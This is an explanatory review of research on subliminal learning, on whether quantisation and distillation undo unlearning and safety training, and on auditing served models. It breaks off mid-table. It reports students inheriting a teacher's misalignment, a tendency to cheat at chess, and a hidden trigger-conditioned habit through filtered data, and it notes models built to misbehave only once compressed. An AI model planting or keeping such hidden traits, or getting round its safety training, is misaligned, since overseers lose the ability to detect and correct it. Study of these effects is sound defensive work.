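A student can pick up a trait from its teacher even when nothing in the training text mentions it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported this in *Subliminal Learning*, which *Nature* published in April 2026. In their best-known experiment, a language model told to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. This matters for safety because a developer who read or filtered the training data would find nothing wrong with it.

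### From number lists to a favourite animal

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with small open models, mainly a Qwen model with 7 billion weights:

1. Give the teacher a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, saying that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. Ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
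3. Discard every reply that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Fine-tune the student, a fresh copy of the same model, on these lists without showing it the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each, and count how often it mentions cats.

When the trait was a love of wolves, the share of the student's answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9 per cent to as much as 50.4 per cent with Qwen's default system prompt in both training and testing. The share reached 97.9 per cent with a prompt that called the student ChatGPT.

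Fine-tuning on any numbers might change a model's answers, so researchers also train control students on number lists from a teacher without the trait. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, did this with five models of 1.5 to 8 billion weights. The probability that an answer began with the animal's name, averaged over the course of training, rose by a mean of 3.0 percentage points with a biased teacher and 0.03 points in the controls. The change varied widely between models, from a gain of 9.1 points in the largest Qwen model to a loss of 0.2 in the smallest.

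Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. In the mathematics version, the teacher was misaligned (it tended to give harmful answers), and its student picked up some of this misalignment. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, added seven new kinds of data, including lists of people's names and summaries of news stories. They used word rules and a second language model to remove references to the animal, but every kind of data still transmitted at least some of the preferences.

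### Why the starting weights matter

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that the preference for owls passed between copies of one model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. It assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights and that the teacher's weights then change by a small amount δ. If the student takes one small gradient step towards the teacher's outputs, that step cannot point away from δ, whatever the inputs.

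The reason is easiest to see when training minimises the squared difference between the two models' outputs. Let *J* be the matrix of slopes that gives the effect of each weight on each output at the shared starting point. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*δ, and the student's gradient step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*J*δ. The inner product of this step with δ is proportional to

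δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*δ = ‖*J*δ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or, in rare cases, at right angles to it.

A hypothetical model has two weights, *a* and *b*, both starting at 0. Its trait is *a*, and its output on an unrelated task is *a* + *b*. Training a teacher on the trait raises *a* to 0.1, which also raises its unrelated output to 0.1. A student with the same starting weights is then trained to give 0.1 on the unrelated task. Gradient descent raises both of its weights to 0.05, so the student acquires half of the teacher's trait without any training on it. If the student were instead a different model whose unrelated output is *b* − *a*, matching the teacher's 0.1 would lower *a* to −0.05 and move the student away from the trait.

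The theorem covers one small training step and does not establish how much of the trait the student acquires. Real training takes many steps, and the student is usually trained on sampled text instead of the teacher's exact probabilities.

Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated this 100 times. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. They trained the teacher on real digits, using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55 per cent of real digits on average, with results ranging from 26 to 76 per cent, compared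 with about 10 per cent for guessing.

This is possible because all 13 outputs depend on the same hidden layers. About 78 per cent of the student's training steps also slightly improved its digit recognition. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that improved digit recognition, the student matched the extra outputs as well as before but recognised only 10 per cent of digits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses the same set-up by calculating how a training step on a noise image changes the network's answer on a real one.

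In these small networks, the student and teacher do not need identical starting weights. In *Learning Through Noise* (2026), Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues gave the student new random hidden layers, and it still learned to recognise digits if there were enough extra outputs. A student with a different architecture could also learn. However, the final layer, which turns the hidden layers' activity into outputs, had to match the teacher's. With a random final layer for the digits, accuracy stayed at chance. Language models from different developers usually have different vocabularies and output layers, so this result is consistent with the failed transfer from GPT-4.1 to Qwen.

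### How can numbers carry a preference?

One explanation is that some tokens are entangled, so making one more likely also makes another more likely. Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* gives the example of "owl" and "087". An instruction to love owls slightly raises the probability of "087", and the difference adds up over about 30,000 sampled number tokens. Training on lists with extra 087s might then make "owl" more likely.

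Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues tested this in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* by training students without the entangled tokens, and the students still picked up the preference. They traced it instead to divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different favourite animals would write different numbers. These make up about 5 per cent of the tokens, and leaving them out of training removed the effect. This shows where the signal is but not how it produces a preference.

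Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation for that step. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They calculated one for the teacher and one for the student:

*v*(teacher) = average of [ *h*(trait prompt, *x*) − *h*(neutral prompt, *x*) ]

*v*(student) = average of [ *h*(neutral prompt, *x*) after training − *h*(neutral prompt, *x*) before training ]

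Here *h* is the model's activations and *x* is a request to continue a list of numbers. The first vector measures how the instruction to love cats changes the teacher's activations, and the second measures how training on the numbers changes the student's.

The two vectors grew more alike during training, whereas the similarity stayed at about 0.1 in students of neutral teachers. Blank and colleagues then removed the teacher's vector but kept its instruction about cats, and the resulting numbers transmitted almost nothing. When they instead added the vector without the instruction, the numbers transmitted the preference. Cancelling a trained student's vector removed more than half of the trait.

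These interventions give the steering account more support than the entanglement account, but the steering account is still incomplete. Adding the student's vector to an untrained Qwen model reproduced only part of the preference for cats. The results were also less clear after ten passes through the training data than after two.

The account also explains why transfer usually fails between unrelated models. Each model represents a concept with its own pattern of activations, so the traces that one model's vector leaves in a list of numbers have little effect on another model. Steering the OLMo model with its own vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's number lists.

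*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also finds that students imitate their teachers' individual activations rather than broad meanings. In experiments by Blank and colleagues, student models even learned random steering vectors, which correspond to no trait. A student may therefore copy whatever distinguishes its teacher from the original model, and people notice only when the difference affects something they test.

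### Which traits transfer?

Blank and colleagues tested preferences for 16 animals and found that a preference tended to transfer to the student if its steering vector could produce it in an untrained model. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither the steering vector nor the training produced the preference. The preference for peacocks did not transfer after two passes through the data but did after ten.

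The type of data also affects whether a trait passes to the student, so a trait that does not pass through one dataset may pass through another. Egan and colleagues found that summaries of news stories transmitted a preference for whales almost every time but did not transmit one for giraffes at all, while lists of names worked well for all nine animals they tried.

The student may also acquire something related to the teacher's trait instead of the same trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured how training on one trait changed the probability of others, and found that the probabilities of similar traits often rose together. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) argues that most experiments can't distinguish a preference for owls from a general tendency to mention owls. Blank and colleagues have some evidence for a real preference, since their students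 never named the cat as their least favourite animal.

Dubiński and colleagues tested more complicated traits, using students that started from the same model as their teachers:

| Trait | Training data | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a small random network's outputs (share of variance explained) | Word lists and ordinary instructions | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.27 for a simple linear formula |
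| Counting letters in a phrase | Ordinary instructions | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |
| Answering in French if the prompt contains a female name | Number lists | not given | 23.5% | 0.0% for male names |
| Trying to cheat in a chess game | Number lists | 100% | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |

The chess result is the closest to a safety problem. The model could win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the positions on the board. Students of teachers without the cheating vector tried to cheat in at most 7.3 per cent of games, so training on number lists alone did not cause the increase. The French result shows that a student can acquire a conditional habit from data that contain neither the trigger nor the response. An ordinary test that did not include the trigger would miss such a habit.

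Transfer was partial in every case. Three of the four experiments in the table trained the student on the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position. When trained only on sampled text, the student learned nothing about the random network except that answers should consist of four numbers. In the fourth experiment, letter counting, the student needed only the teacher's written answers. The original model could already count letters sometimes, so the training strengthened an existing ability.

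### Can a trait pass between different models?

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that preferences can pass between models from different developers. Each teacher favoured a particular country, person or religion. The teachers answered ordinary instructions, and the researchers filtered out visible references to the favourite. After training on answers from Google's Gemma 3, several other models began to name the teacher's choice when asked for a favourite. The increase varied between students. One preference appeared in 96 per cent of answers from a Qwen model, 74 per cent from a Llama model and 6 per cent from a newer Gemma model, compared with 0 per cent from students of unbiased teachers.

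The effect depended on how open-ended the prompts were. In one experiment, training on answers to the most open-ended prompts raised the favoured option's share above 50 per cent, while training on answers to moderately open-ended ones left it below 20 per cent. A story gives the teacher many more choices of word and subject than a list of numbers does, and some of those choices carry meaning that any model can learn from.

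There are signs that the filtered text still carries some meaning related to a bias. Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier to sort answers into five groups, four with different biases and one with none. It was right about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. A pattern may show across thousands of answers even though each one reveals little.

A trait therefore passes through data such as number lists only when the student and teacher share a starting point, because only a closely related model can pick up the signal. With ordinary prose, a different starting point does not guarantee that the trait stays behind. A company that trains its own model on Claude's answers has a student with a different starting point from the teacher, unlike in the original experiment, but that student could still absorb attitudes that Claude's wording faintly expresses.

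### Would it happen in ordinary training?

Most of these experiments trained only LoRA's added weights. LoRA's rank limits how many independent directions the change to a weight matrix can have. Nief and colleagues found that, with Qwen's default prompt, the preference for wolves reached 50.4 per cent at rank 32 but 22.0 per cent at rank 256. The preference disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues got the same result from full training in three models.

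The effect also depended on the system prompt. When Nief and colleagues trained a student with Qwen's default prompt and tested it with none, wolves appeared in at most 13.1 per cent of answers. The changes that mattered were concentrated at the word "Qwen" in the prompt. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact of LoRA.

That conclusion is reasonable for animal preferences in small open models, but other results limit how far it applies. In *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) transferred some coding ability to a student with full training. They wrote everyday prompts on which the original model was almost evenly split between two words, then asked a teacher with extra coding training to choose. The student's training data were the teacher's 5,664 single-word choices, such as "jacket" instead of "tie".

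With LoRA, students trained on these words solved 51.2 per cent of the 164 problems in a programming test, compared with 45.9 per cent for control students trained on the same words matched to the wrong prompts. That is a difference of about nine problems. With full training, the gap was 4.7 points, or about eight problems. Zhang and colleagues chose the prompts to make the teacher's small differences visible, so data collected for another purpose would probably transmit less.

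A trait can also fail to transfer because of the training method rather than the data. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, found that some models showed no effect with the usual method but did when the researchers trained only the embeddings (the numbers that represent each token at the model's input). Finding no transfer with one method is therefore only weak evidence that another method would not transfer the trait.

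Developers often meet the condition of a shared starting point. DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 both learned from versions of themselves. On-policy distillation also gives the student access to the teacher's probabilities, but the student writes the training text, whereas the teacher wrote it in these language-model experiments. It is unknown how much of a hidden trait would pass between versions of a frontier model.

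### Finding a hidden trait

Any student can learn a trait from text that openly shows it, whatever the student's starting weights, and filtering can remove such text. Filtering works much less well against hidden signals. Draganov and colleagues gave a language model a full description of the hidden bias and had it remove suspicious answers, and they also had another model reword every answer. Neither method reliably stopped the transfer. Tests of the trained students sometimes found the bias, which is a reason to examine the student as well as its data.

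Hu and colleagues look for the trait in the data as a whole by asking which system prompt would make the original model most likely to write them. In theory, the best answer is the prompt the teacher actually had, because any other prompt adds a KL divergence to the loss. Their method, SALVE, searches for it in three steps:

1. Replace the system prompt with a list of adjustable numbers, and train these numbers to make the data as probable as possible.
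2. Ask the model to write out its system prompt in words.
3. Build the prompt sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that make the data most probable.

In 18 of 20 runs on number lists, SALVE produced a prompt that named the teacher's favourite animal. For one set of lists, the prompt described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". The best existing method did this in 7 of 20 runs, and the others never did. SALVE's prompts also named the animal for some data that had no effect on the student. SALVE was less reliable when a steering vector had created the teacher's preference. A trait that a short prompt can't describe may be even harder to find.

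Egan and colleagues examine the changes in the student's weights and don't need to know what trait they are looking for. Their method, STIFLE, trains copies of one model on several different datasets from the same teacher. It assumes that the trait changes the weights in much the same way each time, while useful skills vary from one dataset to the next. If Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and *S* measures how the changes vary between datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is proportional to

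*S*⁻¹Δ̄

In a simple case, this divides the average change in each direction by its variance. Suppose three datasets move the weights by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 in the direction of the trait, and by 2, 6 and 1 in the direction of coding skill. The average is larger for coding (3) than for the trait (1). But the variance is about 4.7 for coding and 0.007 for the trait, so the ratios are about 0.6 and 150.

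Egan and colleagues calculated the direction from nine datasets and removed it from a student trained on a tenth dataset. When they removed the right amount, the animal preference disappeared and performance on the task stayed about the same. Pushing the weights much too far in that direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so an investigator can use this method to identify the trait.

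STIFLE always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so someone still has to interpret the result. The experiments covered one 7-billion-weight model, LoRA training and animal preferences that came from the same system prompt every time. Egan and colleagues argue that a trait is less of a threat if it passes through only some datasets, because students won't inherit it reliably. But a developer with one dataset still has a problem if that dataset transmits the trait, as the news summaries did with the preference for whales.

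*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a third approach, which compares a single student's LoRA update with directions that stand for words in the original model. This approach doesn't need the training data.

### Stopping the transfer

The simplest precaution against signals like those in the number lists is to start the student from a different model than the teacher's. Where that isn't practical, a developer can limit how far the student drifts from its original behaviour. Yanagisawa and colleagues do this with a method they call liminal training, which adds a penalty to the training loss equal to the KL divergence between the predictions of the model the student started from and the student's own. They apply the penalty at full strength during the first pass through the data, then gradually reduce it to zero.

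When students were trained on mathematics reasoning written by biased teachers, the penalty cut the average rise in the animal's probability from 3.3 points to 0.9. Their GSM8K scores rose by 22.2 points, almost as much as the 23.0 without the penalty. Individual models again differed from these averages. Gemma's preference for the animal still rose by 4.1 points, down from 13.3, and Llama's improvement in mathematics shrank by 7.3 points. Rewording the prompts or freezing some layers gave less consistent results.

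Students often acquire the trait early, so applying the penalty only near the end of training worked less well and could also reduce mathematics scores. However, Kitkana and Arora found that liminal training barely helped in the digit network, where accuracy fell only from 55 to 49 per cent. The penalty slowed the transfer at first, but the student caught up as the penalty faded.

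## Do removed abilities stay removed after compression and distillation?

Developers sometimes need to remove something a trained model has learned, such as a person's private details, a copyrighted book or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Retraining the model without the relevant text would work, but is too expensive for a large model. Unlearning is a cheaper substitute that trains the model further so that it behaves as if it had never seen the text. In several experiments, quantising an unlearned model restored much of the lost knowledge. Distilling an unlearned model into a new one made the knowledge harder to recover.

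### Hiding an ability and removing it

Unlearning uses two sets of examples, a forget set and a retain set. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training backwards and makes the forget set less likely. Used alone it tends to wreck the whole model, so developers usually minimise a combined loss:

*L* = *L*(retain) − λ *L*(forget)

Here λ sets how strongly training pushes towards forgetting. The retain term can be the ordinary training loss on the retain set, or a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model's predictions on that set.

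This loss depends only on the model's outputs, and very different weights can produce the same outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions in both languages, until the two almost completely agreed. But when they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The bilingual model's weights had evidently kept something useful for Korean that its outputs no longer showed.

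### What rounding does to a small update

Suppose a group of weights has a 4-bit scale of 0.10, and unlearning lowers two of them by 0.02. The weight that moves from 0.23 to 0.21 rounds to 0.20 both before and after, so its update vanishes. The one that moves from 0.26 to 0.24 rounds to 0.30 before and 0.20 after, so its update grows to a full step. If the largest weight in the group is 0.70, the 8-bit scale is about 0.0055, and both updates survive at roughly their original size:

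| Update | Change at 16 bits | Change at 8 bits | Change at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 to 0.21 | −0.02 | −0.022 | 0 |
| 0.26 to 0.24 | −0.02 | −0.017 | −0.10 |

If grid values are 0.1 apart and weights are spread evenly between them, an update of 0.02 changes the rounded value of one weight in five. Real unlearning can change far fewer. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that more than 99.9 per cent of weights stayed in the same 4-bit interval after standard unlearning. The quantised unlearned model is then almost the same as the quantised original, which still has the knowledge.

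### The first large test

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on MUSE, a benchmark with two collections of text, NEWS and BOOKS. The forget set is BBC articles in NEWS and the Harry Potter novels in BOOKS. MUSE supplies an original model fine-tuned on both the forget and retain sets, and a retrained model trained only on the retain set. Both have 7 billion weights.

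The researchers applied gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation (NPO), a variant of DPO that treats the forget set as replies to avoid. They used each method alone and with each of the two retain terms, then rounded the resulting models' weights to 8 and 4 bits. The table gives two of their measures, both on a scale from 0 to 100. The BOOKS score measures how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the real text, and the NEWS score measures how well the model answers questions about the articles it should have forgotten.

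| Model | BOOKS, verbatim: 16 bits / 4 bits | NEWS, knowledge: 16 bits / 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 / 85.3 | 63.9 / 54.4 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 14.3 / 13.6 | 33.1 / 36.0 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 0.0 / 17.9 | 28.9 / 50.1 |
| Gradient ascent, KL penalty | 13.0 / 75.6 | 27.1 / 50.9 |
| NPO, retain training | 0.4 / 66.0 | 46.1 / 51.4 |
| NPO, KL penalty | 12.4 / 70.9 | 36.6 / 53.7 |

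Rounding to 8 bits restored almost none of the removed knowledge. At 4 bits, GPTQ and AWQ gave about the same results on NEWS as plain rounding. Gradient ascent without a retain term still scored zero at 4 bits, but only because it had destroyed the model's other knowledge as well.

Zhang and colleagues report that, on average across the methods with a retain term, models kept 21 per cent of the knowledge they were meant to forget when run at full precision and 83 per cent when quantised to 4 bits. The 83 per cent figure appears to use the quantised original model as its baseline. In one of the paper's examples, a verbatim score of 75.6 counts as about 89 per cent retention, which fits the quantised original's score of 85.3 but not the full-precision original's 99.8. Comparing all the verbatim and knowledge scores with the full-precision original gives average retention of about 23 per cent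 at full precision and 62 per cent at 4 bits, which is still a large rise.

A model retrained without the articles still scores 33.1 on NEWS, so its score is a better standard for successful forgetting than zero. At 4 bits, the score of the model unlearned with gradient ascent and a KL penalty was 81 per cent of the way from the retrained model's score back to the original model's, with all three models quantised. Quantisation barely changed the retrained model's scores, so it did not supply knowledge that a model had never acquired.

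### Why does the knowledge return?

Zhang and colleagues argue that unlearning updates usually disappear because they are smaller than the rounding step. They write that a weight has to change by more than a step to make a difference, but a much smaller change can be enough if it crosses a rounding boundary, as in the move from 0.26 to 0.24. Across many evenly spread weights, the few updates that rounding enlarges make up, on average, for those it erases. The argument explains why the two rounded models have nearly identical weights, but small differences in weights can still affect behaviour.

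Another explanation comes from Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*. They propose that unlearning hides knowledge only within a narrow region of possible weights, so even a small disturbance can push the model out of it. For weights *W* and a rounding error *E*, the forget loss changes by approximately

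*g*ᵀ*E* + ½ *E*ᵀ*HE*

where *g* is the slope of the loss and *H* its Hessian. If either is large, a small error can change the loss a great deal. In one unlearned NEWS model, the researchers moved the weights in two random directions and found that the forget loss changed much more sharply than the retain loss.

Both explanations may be right. Adding random noise as large as the rounding error would help to tell them apart, because noise, unlike rounding, would not give the original and unlearned models the same weights. If the knowledge still came back, that would favour Wang and colleagues' explanation.

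Rounding also restored abilities that unlearning had damaged by accident. After unlearning by gradient ascent with a KL penalty, the score for NEWS knowledge the model was meant to keep rose from 23.1 at full precision to 45.8 at 4 bits. This suggests that rounding moved the model back towards the original overall, restoring the forgotten articles along with other knowledge.

### Later results are less uniform

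Wang and colleagues report a rise from 13 to 54 per cent on NEWS, but their baseline scores are the ones Zhang and colleagues published, so their figures don't independently confirm the effect.

In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) ran the same six methods on MUSE, and most forgetting scores stayed level or fell at 4 bits. Many of the unlearned models had forgotten little, so there was not much to recover. But gradient ascent with either retain term brought the verbatim score on BOOKS down to zero, and it stayed there after 4-bit rounding. These results are better read as a partial failure to reproduce Zhang and colleagues' account, though the paper presents them as consistent with it.

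Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, found that unlearned knowledge returned in a different set-up. They kept the weights of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 in 4 bits, did the unlearning in LoRA's added weights, and then rounded those too. After unlearning by gradient ascent, this rounding raised accuracy on questions about 40 invented authors from 2.8 to 26.2 per cent. The recovery disappeared when they merged the added weights into the model before rounding to NF4.

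They also call 8-bit rounding harmless because every model scored zero on the forget set at 8 bits. But some of these models had never forgotten the material. One answered 64 per cent of the questions correctly at 16 bits, 61 per cent at 4 bits and none at 8 bits. This suggests the 8-bit test was faulty, so the evidence from Zhang and colleagues is a better reason to think 8 bits is safer.

Some newer unlearning methods hold up well under quantisation. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery of removed knowledge at 8 or 4 bits, either on MUSE or on WMDP, a question set used as a proxy for weapons-related knowledge. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit rounding raised the knowledge score on NEWS by 9.4 points to 28.8, still below the retrained model's 35.4. Knowledge recovery therefore depends on the unlearning method as well as the number of bits.

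### Making unlearning survive

If small updates are the problem, larger ones should help. Zhang and colleagues' remedy, SURE, raises the learning rate tenfold and changes only the parts of the model that most affect the forget loss. Wang and colleagues simulate rounding during training on the most sensitive weights, and update only the layers that matter most for forgetting. The table compares the two for gradient ascent with a KL penalty on NEWS, all at 4 bits:

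| Model | Forgotten knowledge (lower is better) | Retained knowledge (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| SURE | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 33.0 | 38.9 |
| Retrained model | 36.0 | 46.5 |

Both remedies bring forgetting to the level of the retrained model, but they also remove knowledge the model should have kept. On BOOKS, the TriviaQA score of one combination with SURE fell from an already low 6.7 to 0.

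Abitante and colleagues used LoRA for unlearning, which allows a higher learning rate, and merged the adapter into the model before quantising it. On BOOKS, one such model scored zero at 4 bits on the knowledge it was meant to forget, and kept nearly as much of the knowledge it was meant to retain as the quantised original did. On NEWS, the same method removed almost none of the targeted knowledge.

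Khan and Sohel's remedy passed their test at every precision because it made the model forget nearly everything. Accuracy on the retain set was 4.5 per cent, compared with 52.1 per cent for ordinary gradient ascent. They conclude that no method combined good forgetting, useful retained knowledge and resistance to rounding. But their results include an exception. One of three runs of an existing method, SalUn, met their forgetting limit at every precision, and SalUn's retained accuracy at those settings averaged 58 per cent.

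### Does the argument extend to refusals?

Refusal training also changes the weights of a model that already has the unwanted ability, so rounding might undo it in the same way. This is more likely if the updates are small. Zhang and colleagues note that three unlearning benchmarks use learning rates of at most 0.00001, while Meta pretrained its 8-billion-weight Llama 3 at up to 0.0003. Safety training may involve many more steps and examples than unlearning a few books, so it may change the weights enough to survive rounding.

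Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model to reply "I do not know the answer" to questions about famous people, which lowered its score on those questions from 76.4 to 25.7. After 4-bit rounding, the score rose to 47.3, so a refusal taught through light fine-tuning can partly disappear.

The effect of quantisation on full safety training is harder to interpret, but it looks more like general damage than a return to the base model. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* reports scores for an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on SafetyBench, which measures safety across seven tasks. The base model scored 50.3 and the fine-tuned one 62.6. Storing the fine-tuned model's weights and activations in 4 bits with QuaRot moved its score back towards the base model's, to 54.8, but also reduced its accuracy on general tests from 68.0 to 63.0 per cent, below the base model's 67.2. With plain rounding,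 the safety score was 37.5, far below the base model's.

Rounding may erase some safety training and so contribute to lost refusals in some models, particularly after a light safety patch, but this can't explain all the changes that researchers have measured. Erasing safety training would tend to make quantised models comply with more harmful requests, yet one of Kaya's models complied with fewer.

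### Distilling the unlearned model

Lee and colleagues' bilingual experiment suggests that discarding the old weights could remove an ability more thoroughly. In their main experiments, they suppressed an ability with one of three standard unlearning methods, then trained a randomly initialised student of the same size to match the unlearned model's predictions.

The researchers used two tasks. In one, models with about 100 million weights had to forget Korean but keep English. In the other, models with about 300 million weights had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The best unlearning method for arithmetic cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87 to 1 per cent, and on addition and subtraction from 88 to 80 per cent.

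The student's training text still included Korean or multiplication, but the researchers had trained the best teacher to spread its predictions evenly over the vocabulary on such text, so the student had little to learn from them.

To test whether the removal lasted, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the forgotten material for 500 steps. They tried ten learning rates and reported the one that restored the ability best. Distilled students relearned much more slowly than models that had only undergone unlearning, and some came close to a model trained from scratch on filtered data. Students were less resistant to relearning when their teacher was poor, as happened with one of the arithmetic methods.

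Training a student from nothing is expensive, so the researchers also developed a cheaper version called UNDO:

1. Suppress the ability with an ordinary unlearning method.
2. Damage a copy of the unlearned model by shrinking its weights and adding noise.
3. Train the damaged copy to match the unlearned model until it recovers at least 95 per cent of the retained performance, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

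The damaged weights are

*W*(damaged) = (1 − α) *W*(unlearned) + αβ*N*

where *N* is random noise, β sets its size, and α determines how much of the old model goes. With α at 0.6, a weight of 0.23 shrinks to 0.092 before the noise is added. Larger values of α gave more resistance to relearning but required more training to repair the damage. At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data with 60 to 80 per cent of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires someone to label all of it.

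The advantage was smaller on a real pretrained model. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Google's Gemma 2 2B to remove the biological and cyber knowledge tested by WMDP. This slowed relearning but lowered the model's MMLU score by an average of 4.88 per cent, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. With stronger damage (α = 0.6), MMLU accuracy recovered to only 25 per cent, which is chance level, compared with 55 per cent for the original. The researchers attribute this to too little training, since they used 300 million tokens to repair a model that Google had trained on 2 trillion. That is plausible, but these experiments don't show whether the method works as well on a large model.

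Lee and colleagues measured relearning but did not test whether rounding the weights restores removed abilities. A student trained from random weights should resist this too, because it has no earlier state that contains the knowledge. The retrained models in Zhang and colleagues' tests also stayed stable at 4 bits. Starting from random weights also means that the student no longer shares the teacher's initial weights, and subliminal transfer through number lists depended on that sharing.

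Most distilled models, including the Ministral models and DeepSeek's R1 students, start from pretrained weights instead. If a developer used unlearning to remove an ability from the teacher, such a student could still have that ability from its own pretraining.

### Testing whether an ability is gone

A low score on the forget set at full precision shows only that the full-precision model does not display the knowledge. A developer who plans to release a 4-bit version has to repeat the test on that version. If the weights will be published, the developer should also test the common 4-bit formats, because anyone who downloads the model can quantise it to 4 bits without access to the forgotten text. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a framework for testing unlearning in models that also process images, tests plain rounding, GPTQ and AWQ separately and keeps the forgotten material out of the calibration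 data.

The framework counts a higher score after rounding as recovery of the target knowledge only if scores on a matched control set don't rise by a similar amount. This rule helps explain a result, but it is the wrong one for deciding whether a release is acceptable. In the NEWS experiment with gradient ascent and a KL penalty, scores rose by 23.8 points on forgotten knowledge and 22.7 on retained knowledge, so the rise might not count as recovery, but the owner of the articles would find that the model could answer questions about them again.

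A more direct test for hidden knowledge is to fine-tune the model briefly on related material and compare how fast it learns with how fast a model trained without that material does. Tests at full precision can also miss behaviour that was hidden deliberately, since researchers have built models that seem harmless at full precision but misbehave once compressed.

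## How can a user or auditor check which model is being served?

Testing every version of a model is of little use to people who don't know which version they are using. Someone who downloads a model has its files, but someone who uses an API sends requests to an endpoint (the web address where a provider offers the model) and gets only text back. The provider chooses the serving stack, which is the hardware, software and settings that run the model, and the model's name doesn't specify most of those choices.

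### One name, many configurations

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists 21 endpoints that offered Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model providers. Two advertised 16-bit weights, ten 8-bit and three 4-bit, and six gave no precision. Providers also choose the default temperature, the system prompt and any repetition penalties, usually without documenting them. Alibaba's own endpoint appears to apply a presence penalty of about 1.5, which lowers the logit of every token that has already appeared. At a temperature of 1, this cuts the odds of repeating such a token by a factor of about 4.5. The researchers probed 36 endpoints serving either this model or one from Google, and six seemed to ignore the temperature the user requested.

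Some serving settings, such as the prompt template and the precision of the key-value cache, can change how often a model refuses even when its weights stay the same.

### Why the same request gets different replies

Even a fixed configuration can give different replies to the same prompt at a temperature of zero, where the program always picks the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test in which a 235-billion-weight Qwen model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different replies. The most common reply appeared 78 times, so two replies picked at random would have matched less than 8 per cent of the time. All the replies began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

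This happens because rounded sums depend on the order of the additions. For example, on a computer that keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,230 twice gives 1,230, but adding the two 4s together first gives 1,240.

The order of the additions changes because the software groups them differently depending on the batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. One user's reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. Thinking Machines rejects the common explanation that the order changes because a chip's parallel cores finish unpredictably, since repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip gave exactly the same numbers.

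When the company rewrote the relevant operations to add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test with an 8-billion-weight model, this change raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds. Nearly all providers run the faster software, whose replies can vary, so one unexpected reply is weak evidence of which model produced it.

### When a provider's model gets worse

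Between August and early September 2025, faults in Anthropic's serving stack made some of Claude's replies worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs:

| Fault | Start | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
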